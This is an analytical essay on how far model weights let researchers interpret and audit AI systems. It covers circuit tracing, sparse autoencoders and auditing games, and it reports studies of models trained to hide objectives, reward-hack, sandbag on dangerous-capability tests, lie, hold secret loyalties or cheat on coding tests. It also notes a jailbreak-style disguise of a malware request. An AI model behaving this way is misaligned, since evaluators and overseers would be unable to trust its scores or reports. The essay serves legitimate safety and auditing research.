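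Langosco and colleagues infer the agent's goal from its moves. By their definition, the agent has a goal if some kind of reward explains those moves better than a fixed set of reactions would. They add that their experiments do not show that the agent searches for ways to reach a target, and that an agent can pursue the wrong goal without searching.

Researchers may still find some goals inside a network. A language model can describe goals in words, so it must represent them somehow, and a goal it pursues might have its own direction in the activations. Researchers can test this by having one team plant an objective in a model and another team look for it. But failing to find a place where a hidden aim is stored does not show that the model has none.

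### More than one explanation

The dispute about addition raises the question of whether a network has a single correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks so small that a computer could check a vast number of possible explanations. One network, with two inputs and two layers of three neurons, computed "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1. One can compute this as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers asked which method the network used.

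They began with circuits, which are parts of a network that can perform its task with the rest switched off. They found 85 circuits in this network that gave the right answer every time, and on average each could be read as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways. Then they started with two methods the network might be using and looked for neurons whose activations matched the steps. Both methods fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. By the standards that interpretability researchers use, the network had more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

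No network had only one explanation based on circuits. Increasing the number of neurons per layer from two to five raised the typical number of these explanations from 38 to 910,000.

These numbers might be better on other tasks. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, apart from some random noise that the researchers added, so many explanations can fit them all. The number of explanations fell when the researchers trained a network to do several tasks at once, as a language model does. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toy models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

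Later work suggests that it does not disappear. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, and attributes this to superposition. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports different circuits for the same task in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It found that these circuits did the same computation with different parts, which is reassuring for anyone who cares more about how a model does a task than where. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its circuits were not interchangeable in this way, and that the evidence for a circuit changed with choices that a careful researcher could reasonably make either way.

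*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Researchers often find out what a neuron does by switching it off, either by setting its activation to zero or by replacing it with a value from another input. In one of this paper's studies, the two methods disagreed completely about the same neurons. Looking for features first does not solve the problem, because features can also be divided up in more than one way, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out.

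Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that a model can have more than one explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. If an explanation lets people predict and control a model, perhaps it need not be the only one. That seems right as long as the explanations agree about every input that matters. The three versions of the weather model agreed on all the training data but gave 20, 30 and 0 on the sunny day. An auditor with an explanation that fits every test so far needs to know whether another explanation fits them equally well and predicts something dangerous on other inputs.

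### Determining and explaining

Someone might object that these difficulties don't matter, because the weights and code still determine what a model does. People who have them can run the model to find out what it will do.

Anyone with the weights can run the model, on one input at a time. For the network that adds hours on a 113-hour clock, that is enough to learn everything about its behaviour, because a computer can try all 12,769 sums in moments. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Safety questions, such as whether the model ever helps to build a weapon, usually concern every possible prompt, and running the model on a million of them leaves nearly all the others untried. An explanation of why the model behaves as it does could also show what it would do in cases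 nobody has tried.

*If Anyone Builds It* compares the problem to explaining a car's differential, the mechanism that lets the two wheels on an axle turn at different speeds. In principle the laws of physics determine everything it does, but someone who asks how it works wants to know how the gears fit together. Weights likewise describe a network completely, but at too low a level to be useful. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds that a mechanism should show people how to change what a system does, and that the obvious parts of a network, its neurons and weights, often don't match the parts that do a particular job.

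Yudkowsky and Soares give Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example of a system whose engineers did understand its numbers. They could say what every number meant and roughly what would happen if they changed one, because they had put each number there for a reason. As with the weather model, having Deep Blue's numbers was nearly the same as understanding them.

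The objection is right that the weights leave nothing out, and researchers who have them can do things that biologists cannot: record every activation, repeat an experiment exactly, or change one connection and leave the rest alone. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares think that biologists understand living things better than anyone understands AI models, even without being able to read off the position of every atom in a cell.

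## What can interpretability researchers do with the weights, and how far does it get them?

Researchers who have a model's weights can observe its internal computation as it runs, find some of the concepts it uses, and change that computation to see what happens. On some prompts, they can explain with good evidence how a commercial language model reached its answer. They have also measured how much their explanations leave out, and it is a lot, even when the researchers work for the company that trained the model.

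### Recording activations and training probes

The most basic operation is recording a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token of a text at each layer. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, each list has 8,192 numbers. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, recorded activations from this model and nine other open-weight ones on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. That much text produces about 41 billion numbers at a single layer of the Llama model. Anyone with the same weights and texts can repeat the recording and catch a mistake in it, but the recording doesn't explain anything by itself.

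To find out whether the activations contain a particular piece of information, researchers can train a probe. Like the weather model, a probe is a simple formula that multiplies each number it is given by a weight and adds up the results. The researcher trains it on activations from texts that people have labelled, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews, and it can then score new reviews. The probe has failed if it can't sort reviews that were not in its training data. Even if it sorts them correctly, it may have learned the wrong thing. For example, the favourable reviews may have been longer, so a careful researcher also tests the probe on long unfavourable ones. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

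### Learning a dictionary of features

A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, the tool in the Anthropic work that Casper reviewed, finds features that nobody has named in advance. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual formula. The autoencoder takes the activations x from one layer and computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

where M and b are learned numbers and ReLU is the rule that turns negatives into zero. The list c is much longer than x, but training pushes nearly all its entries to zero for any one token. Each entry has its own direction, d, and the autoencoder tries to rebuild the activations from the few entries that remain:

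x ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + …

Researchers call the whole set of directions a dictionary. Alibaba's Qwen Team trained dictionaries for seven of its models and published them as *Qwen-Scope* (2026). Most have between 32,000 and 128,000 features, of which at most 50 or 100 are active for any token. To learn what a feature means, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly, or have a language model read them and write a description.

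Several results can show that a dictionary is bad. The rebuilt activations may differ so much from the originals that the model works worse when researchers substitute them. A feature's description may not predict which new texts will activate it. A second training run with different random starting numbers may produce different features, which means that at least some of them reflect how the dictionary was trained and not how the model works.

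### Changing activations to test a cause

With a direction in hand, researchers can test whether it affects what the model does. They run a prompt, add some multiple of the direction to the activations at one layer, and let the model carry on from there:

new h = h + α × d

Here h is the original list of activations, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. Researchers then compare the model's output with and without the change.

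The Qwen Team investigated a model that mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. When the team ranked the model's features by how active they were, one associated with Chinese text stood out. Suppressing it removed the Chinese and left the English answer. In another test, turning up a feature for classical Chinese made a model continue a modern story in a classical style.

The explanation would have been wrong if suppressing the feature had made no difference, and doubtful if suppressing unrelated features had worked just as well. The experiment shows that the feature helped to produce the Chinese text, but not why the English prompt activated it. It is also a single example that the Qwen Team chose to illustrate its tools, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

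### Tracing a circuit

Circuit tracing tries to connect the features into a sequence of steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method Anthropic developed for this:

1. Train a "replacement model", in which features stand in for the neurons. The part that does this, a transcoder, differs from a sparse autoencoder in that it predicts what the neurons will output instead of rebuilding activations that already exist.
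2. Run one prompt and record which features are active. Add an "error node" wherever the features fail to reproduce the original model's activations.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer, by multiplying its activation by the strength of the connection.
4. Remove the features and connections that contribute little, then group and label the rest by hand.
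5. Change the most important features in the original model and check that the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. When prompted to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It might have memorised the connection between the two cities or worked out the state first. The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. It also showed a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating at the same time.

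To test the diagram, the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with California ones, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied on the shortcut alone, replacing the Texas features should have made no difference.

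More surprisingly, the same method showed that before starting the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model already had features active for words that could end it, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". Changing these features changed the word at the end of the line. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan ahead, or their tools sometimes fail to detect the planning.

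Anthropic's researchers were studying their own company's model, so they didn't need public weights for any of this, but they did need access to the model's internals. Claude would answer "Austin" to the question about Dallas whichever route it used, so the answer alone couldn't show them the route.

### Comparing versions of a model

Researchers can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning. They run the same texts through both versions and look for differences in the activations or the features. Subtracting one set of weights from the other shows exactly which numbers changed, but not what the changes mean.

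Dictionaries can help here if researchers can tell a change in the model from a change in the dictionary. One approach trains a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on two sets of activations at once. Delisle and Tan trained several crosscoders on activations from Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and compared the results. Of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions, only 3 to 4 per cent had a match in another run. After the researchers corrected for unusually large activations, 83 to 93 per cent did. A feature that appears new after fine-tuning in a single run might therefore be an accident of the crosscoder's training.

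Fully open models allow the same comparison throughout training. The research group EleutherAI built the Pythia models for this purpose, training them all on the same data in the same order and releasing 154 checkpoints for each. The Olmo study that Steen-James described went further by adding new information to the training data. To show that the added text caused a change, researchers need a comparison, such as similar facts that they left out. If the model improved on those facts too, the added text would not explain the change.

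*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on training data, notes that a model's parameters contain no links back to the data that shaped them, so researchers need both the parameters and the data to investigate where a particular piece of data ended up. With a small, fully open model, they could also remove that piece and retrain the model, which is probably the best test of whether it caused a given behaviour. Retraining the smallest Olmicro would take only about a day.

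### The public tools

Few researchers could afford to build all these tools from scratch, so public collections matter a great deal. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes one of the most complete collections, released in December 2025. The collection has dictionaries and transcoders for every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, and each dictionary for a base model comes with a version adapted to the matching chat model. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-27B* page lets people browse the largest model's features online. The site also has tools for tracing circuits and steering models.

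*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists other available transcoders, including several made by individuals. According to its subtitle, many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, researchers using transcoders have partly rediscovered neurons that they could have studied directly.

| Collection | Models covered | Largest model | Main tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion parameters | Dictionaries and transcoders |
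| Gemma Scope 2 | Ten Gemma 3 models | 27 billion | Dictionaries and transcoders for every layer |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 35 billion | Dictionaries for every layer |
| Individual developers' transcoders | Qwen 3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 | 14 billion | Transcoders, some of them cross-layer |

The best tools are publicly available only for small models. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to every later layer. The public cross-layer transcoders listed in the inventory and Google DeepMind's announcement cover models with 2 billion parameters or fewer. For larger models, researchers have to use a separate transcoder for each layer, which produced less complete explanations in Anthropic's tests.

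Training dictionaries takes a lot of compute, partly because they can be larger than the model. Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers, each with 5,120 activations per token, and the Qwen Team gave each layer a dictionary of 81,920 features. Each dictionary has one table to compute the features and another to rebuild the activations, for a total of 2 × 5,120 × 81,920 numbers, or about 839 million. Together, the 64 dictionaries have about 54 billion numbers, twice as many as the model.

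### Faults in a power-grid model

Released weights have also helped outsiders find faults in models other than language models. Peng and Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, examined neural networks that help run electricity grids. Grid operators must decide how much each power station should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading any part of the grid. Calculating this exactly is slow, so researchers train networks to approximate the answer.

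Peng and Nair tested whether these networks gave the same answer for different descriptions of the same grid, such as listing its junctions in another order or splitting one generator into two with the same total output. They tried 13 such changes on two published, trained models and 15 networks with random weights. Each of these 17 set-ups failed at least six of the tests.

They then looked for the cause in GridSFM-Open, one of the two published models. They followed the calculation for two descriptions of a grid and found that the numbers already differed before they reached the neural network. By reading the code that prepares the data, the researchers found four probable reasons:

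- When the program joined its lists of power lines and transformers, it counted the lists instead of the items in them.
- It summarised the grid using up to 64 junctions, which it chose partly by their position in the list.
- It recorded the direction of flow even on lines with almost no flow, where the direction was just rounding error.
- The set of loops it identified in the grid depended on the order of the rows.

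The first is an ordinary bug, and the others are questionable design choices. To test these explanations, Peng and Nair replaced some of the intermediate numbers for a relabelled grid with the matching numbers from the original description. On one grid with 500 junctions, the discrepancy was 30.48. Replacing the first group of numbers reduced it only to 30.47, but replacing the record of which lines belonged to which loops reduced it to about 0.00005, so almost all of the difference on this grid came from the loops. Large discrepancies remained under some of the other changes, and nobody has repaired the program, retrained the model and tested it again.

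This is a success for openness, but mostly for open code. The faults were in readable code, so the argument that many readers will find faults applies to them. Peng and Nair used the weights to test whether training had taught the model to compensate for the faults. It had not, since the trained model failed the same tests as versions with random weights and usually gave larger discrepancies. They did not work out what the network computes.

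Peng and Nair write that their findings depended on the two models being open. They also suggest that developers of closed models could run the tests privately and publish signed results. Outsiders would then learn that a model had failed, but they would have to rely on the developer to find out why.

### How much circuit tracing explains

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their diagrams gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they said this figure was hard to measure precisely. Their published examples are the successes, and even in those they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

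Ameisen and colleagues measured the method more systematically, mainly on a smaller model with 18 layers. Their best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. They had left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. Adding error nodes for a particular prompt makes the replacement model's output match the original's exactly, but these nodes stand for whatever the features missed, and nobody can interpret them.

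The researchers used two scores to measure how much of a diagram consisted of features instead of errors. "Completeness", which counts the direct inputs to each important part of the diagram, was 0.80. "Replacement", a stricter score which counts whole routes from the prompt to the answer, was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, as in most of the public tools for larger models, completeness was 0.78 and replacement was 0.37.

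A replacement model can also reach the right answer in a different way from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged more and more in later layers. Still, the diagrams predicted fairly well which features would affect which others in the original model, with a correlation of 0.72.

The method doesn't explain why the model attends to some earlier tokens and not others, and sometimes that is the whole explanation. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the diagram showed that Claude answered "B" because "B" was marked as correct, but not how the model knew that 1945 was the right year. Anthropic's researchers have since developed a way to trace some of what determines the model's attention. The method also failed when they disguised a request for malicious software with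 misspellings and odd capital letters. Claude refused the request, but nearly everything in the diagram for the disguised words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't find out why. This gap matters because people who try to trick a model often use strange text.

### How good the dictionaries are

In 2026, Delisle and Tan showed that the standard way of scoring reconstruction can make a dictionary look far better than it is. In the middle layers of many language models, a few activations are enormous, and most of the variation between tokens lies along one direction. A dictionary that reconstructs this direction accurately gets a nearly perfect score even if it reconstructs everything else badly.

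Suppose 99.9 per cent of the variation lies along this direction. If a dictionary reproduces that part perfectly but misses a third of the remaining 0.1 per cent, it misses only about 0.03 per cent of the total. Delisle and Tan found nearly this result in Qwen-2.5-7B, where their dictionary explained 99.96 per cent of the variation overall but left 33 per cent of the variation outside the main direction unexplained. Across the models they tested, the unexplained share outside the main direction ranged from 12 to 33 per cent.

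This problem affects some public dictionaries much more than others. The error outside the main direction was 2 to 5 per cent higher than the usual score in Llama Scope, about twice the usual score in Gemma Scope 2, and typically 99 times the usual score in Qwen-Scope. But the Qwen Team had left extreme activations out of training. When Delisle and Tan also left out the most extreme activations, which made up under 1 per cent of the total, the difference almost disappeared. Qwen-Scope's usual scores are therefore a fair guide for ordinary tokens.

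The same direction also makes dictionaries less repeatable. A dictionary can build it from many different combinations of features, just as any two weights that added up to 1 fitted the temperatures, and each training run produces a different combination. Delisle and Tan counted a feature as shared if another run produced one pointing within about 45 degrees of it. They ranked features by how much worse the model predicted text when each was removed. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

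Much of this can be fixed. When Delisle and Tan removed the main direction before training a dictionary and added it back afterwards, between 73 and 99.5 per cent of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. This also reduced the unexplained part from 33 to about 22 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B, though the improvement in other models was under 5 per cent. Across whole dictionaries, only 44 to 68 per cent of features recurred even after the correction. That is better than the 30 per cent Paulo and Belrose reported for Llama 3 8B in 2025, but the models and training settings differed.

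A feature that recurs may still be a poor tool for controlling a model. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by changing five features, as if the subject of the sentence had become singular or plural. Agreement between subject and verb is one of the simplest rules in English grammar, and the models they tested follow it easily. To count as a success, the choice also had to stay the same when they made a similar change for a noun that was not the subject. With features from the uncorrected ranking, the method never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. When they kept the same dictionaries but excluded the misleading features, it succeeded 9, 32 and 4 per cent of the time, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded about 64 per cent of the time with either ranking.

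### What the developers say about their own models

Anthropic's researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights and could consult the colleagues who had trained it, and the company also had the code and data. No public release could have given outsiders more. The researchers still had to trace circuits to try to understand the model, and they failed on most of the prompts they tried, so having all the parts of a model is not enough to understand it.

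Developers acknowledge how little they understand about their models. Amodei wrote in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might have a billion or more concepts. In the paper presenting its tools for studying its own models, the Qwen Team likewise calls the way language models reach decisions "largely opaque".

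Two leading teams have also changed their plans. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues at Google DeepMind, announced in December 2025 that their team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems it could solve more directly. The company released Gemma Scope 2 that month, but said it had given basic research on such tools a lower priority. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic. Lindsey's team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

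These changes don't show that full understanding is impossible. Lindsey's reasons include a growing need for interpretability. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more. Anthropic has also had to investigate why its models attacked real computer systems. In 2025, Amodei thought interpretability would probably become a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years, and complained that it got less attention than new models did. The developers might understand more if they had put more resources into it. But a defender of the strong form can't use this excuse without conceding that understanding a model takes years of research even after one has the weights.

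### Would independent research shrink without open weights?

Supporters of open weights can accept this argument and still object that it concerns only what developers know. If nobody published weights, outsiders could do much less of the remaining research. Amodei provides some support for this, calling interpretability "a natural fit for academic and independent researchers" because they can study many parts of it without huge computing resources.

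For example, Delisle and Tan at the University of Chicago found a flaw in a standard measurement by comparing models from OpenAI, EleutherAI, Alibaba, Meta and Google. They could not have done this through the ordinary interface to a closed model. Open weights also let others repeat an experiment years later. Michaelov and colleagues point out that nobody can now replicate studies of the two 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 whose results differed so much, because OpenAI no longer offers either.

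If developers stopped publishing weights, researchers could continue this work using the copies they already have. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is still useful. But findings from older models may not apply to newer ones, and findings from one model don't always apply to others of the same period. The most important features were less repeatable than average in seven of the ten models that Delisle and Tan tested, but not in either of the Gemma models, so researchers who had only Gemma might have missed the problem.

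Computing power already limits what outsiders can do with the weights they have. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes. Delisle and Tan used two Nvidia H200 chips for theirs, each with 141 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need about 40 such chips at the same precision. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would still need at least ten to hold the weights, and more for the activations and any dictionary. The largest model in the public collections above has 35 billion parameters, one-eightieth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

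Smaller models are a reasonable substitute for some purposes, but they are less capable. Mozilla used an index of performance on many tasks to compare the best models that people could run on different kinds of hardware. In September 2026, the best model for a single server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below it. A laboratory with one chip can study how a model handles grammar or simple facts, but it may not be able to study abilities that only the largest models have.

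Open models' lag behind closed ones is a smaller obstacle. Mozilla cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the lag averages about four months, and Mozilla's own calculation, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, gives 4.4 months. Building interpretability tools can take longer. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 but did not publish Gemma Scope 2, its tools for studying that model, until nine months later. By then there were more capable open models that the tools did not cover.

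An open model that catches up with a closed one in ability is still a different model. Outsiders with enough chips can study how Kimi K3.1 Pro solves problems without writing out its reasoning, if it can, and they may learn something general about how models do this. But to find out what Claude Mythos 5.2 is doing when it leaves its reasoning out, they would need access to that model.

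## When auditors look for a hidden behaviour, how much does access to the weights help?

An auditor has to decide by a deadline whether something is wrong with a particular model, whereas interpretability researchers can pick a behaviour that looks tractable and spend months on it. Researchers test how well auditors do this with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another team tries to find it. Because the first team knows what the behaviour is, the organisers can check the second team's answer. In these games, access to the weights has helped less than one might expect, and the help has come from running and retraining the model freely at least as often as from looking inside it.

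### One hidden objective, four teams

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had given a language model a hidden aim, a form of reward hacking, which means seeking high scores from whatever grades the model instead of doing the task well. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of the same kind. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that auditors with the weights and the training data found the aim, while the team that could only query the model through an API did not.

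The successful auditors had both the weights and the training data, while the other team had neither, so the result doesn't show how much the weights alone helped. Someone with the data might find whatever taught the model its aim without using the weights at all. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed one team with only the weights and another with only the data. The weights-only team would have been most informative about open-weight models, which usually come without their training data. The successful auditors were in a position more like that of someone studying a fully open model such as Olmicro.

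There was also only one API team. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance it would be the API team. And the teams knew there was an aim to find, whereas an auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is one.

### Which models are underperforming on purpose?

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors a harder problem by including models that had no hidden behaviour. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. It matters because developers and governments use tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to decide what safeguards a model needs.

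The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, split into two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models for each game, some sandbagging and some harmless. The blue team received the weights, test results and test transcripts, and had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It did not get the training data, so it was in roughly the same position as someone who had downloaded an open-weight model. The rules also did not allow it to compare the models with the originals the red team had started from, which real auditors of a modified public model can often do.

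In a practice game, the blue team had 40 person-hours and mostly read transcripts and varied the prompts. By the end, it was 91 per cent confident that one of the two sandbagging models was sandbagging, 49 per cent confident about the other, and at most 30 per cent confident about any of the three harmless ones. Its strongest evidence came from mistakes in the transcripts, which auditors can notice without the weights. When the first model wrote programs, it left the last row off a table, or rounded to one decimal place when told to use two.

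In the final game, the red team tried much harder and gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary prompts and train probes on the models' activations. It then had 80 more hours in which it could also train the models.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's confidence that it was sandbagging, first phase | Second phase, with training |
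|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

To win, the blue team had to report at least 90 per cent confidence that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and at most 50 per cent that each harmless one was. This rule probably led it to exaggerate. It classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling them all harmless would have got three right. After the first phase it reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging. Yew, the model it suspected most, was a copy of the small model it had been given as a harmless example, with added layers that did nothing.

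The blue team had better evidence than its verdicts suggest. It had trained probes to distinguish the activations of a model told to be honest from those of a model told to be dishonest. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests, more consistently than any other model's. But the team had reasons to distrust the probes. They also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, one for Oak failed the team's own check, and Maple's scores looked high because the team had compared them with too narrow a set of ordinary conversations. The team relied mainly on transcripts and prompts instead, and these misled it. Some prompts improved the performance of harmless models as much as that of sandbagging ones, and Cedar's transcripts contained nothing suspicious.

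Training worked better. The blue team trained a model on one correct solution to a test question and measured how much its score on that test rose. Cedar's scores jumped on several tests, and the team changed its mind about the model. It ran out of time to try this on hacking puzzles. The researchers later found that one solved example would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points. A jump in the score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging, because harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions.

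This method requires changing the weights, and it doesn't show why the model was underperforming. That may not matter to testers who only want to know how dangerous a model could be. One example was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbagging models, so these testers might train every model this way without investigating why it underperforms. Taylor and colleagues recommend something like this for now, although they warn that a model with its own reasons for sandbagging might be harder to train out of it.

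The game included ten models, counting the practice round, and one blue team, which is too few to estimate error rates. The rules also barred the red team from training its models against probes, so probes could do worse against a determined developer. After the game, the researchers used a public dictionary to look for suspicious features. They found some in the sandbagging models, such as one for admitting that information might be wrong. But in the unmodified Llama model, the most active feature on the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, which a blue team could easily have mistaken for a sign of sandbagging.

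### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Human auditors can't repeat the same test, because after the first attempt they know what the hidden behaviour is. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent built on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave it 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The models' answers seldom revealed the behaviour when the agent asked about it.

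In each investigation, the agent could write up to 25,000 tokens and then make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each model with each of 13 sets of tools. Three of the tools let the agent prompt the model in ways that a chat window would not allow. The agent could give the model raw text to continue, have it write the user's next message, or begin the model's answer and let the model finish it. In the "assisted" versions, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the agent.

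| What the agent could use | Kind of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus any one of the three text tools | Control over the raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus assisted continuation of raw text | Control over the raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus assisted writing of user messages | Control over the raw text | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus assisted completion of answers | Control over the raw text | 51.6% |
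| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changing activations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models. Five such tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents about that behaviour and did not resist questioning too strongly. With the models that resisted most, the tools made the agent slightly worse. In the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations, average success was 22.2 per cent and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

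Internal tools helped the agent with some models. Several were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this behaviour in one of these models in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance prompted it to ask about the subject. With a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two assisted text tools, which don't read activations. No white-box tool helped with the models that flattered Anthropic's researchers.

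Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that black-box tools did best, which is right by their definition because the winning tools use only the model's written output. But customers of a closed service often can't use those tools, because the service puts each message into a fixed format and the tools work by departing from it. People who run the weights on their own machines control the entire text. The agent with ordinary chat is the closest match to a customer, and it succeeded much less often than the agent with the best tool. Some of the difference must be due to the second AI model, because the text tools gave no benefit without it. Still, the benchmark suggests that open weights can help auditors even if they never examine the weights themselves.

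The white-box tools may also be more useful than their scores indicate, because the agent sometimes received the right clue and failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expected that more capable agents might make better use of such evidence, and models much stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5 are now available.

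### Where the evidence is

Access to a model's internals also helps auditors more with some questions than with others. Goyal and colleagues tested this by varying how far into a model auditors could see, how many queries they could make, and how large a detector they could train.

Their first task was to measure how differently small classifiers treated two groups of people. With a large enough detector, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is to be expected, because the unfairness they measured is a difference between outputs. In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different one. Given only the final prediction, the detector did no better than chance, however many queries it made. It improved when given access to the layers that had produced the prediction.

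The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Goyal and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. A detector trained on 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90 on average without activations and 0.98 with activations from the layer nearest the output. With those activations, 100 transcripts were enough to score 0.92. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

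These detectors were trained on one kind of lie, in which the model's instructions told it to deceive. On other kinds, the average score for detectors with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, where a model changed its answer because it disapproved of how the user planned to use the answer, detectors for two of the models did no better than chance. Training on more examples usually made the detectors slightly worse at recognising new kinds of lies. An auditor looking for an unknown form of deception can't train a detector on examples of it, so the lower scores are probably the better guide to how detectors would perform in an audit.

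Testing from outside has a similar weakness, because the auditor has to think of the right question. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) examined models with a planted loyalty to a particular person or organisation. Black-box methods, including Petri, could not reliably tell these models from ordinary ones unless the auditor already knew whom they were loyal to, and even then detection rose only modestly. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answered clinical questions, then had an AI agent look for them. Without internal tools, the agent's success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. Black-box audits can therefore look effective when they are tested on models that often mention their biases.

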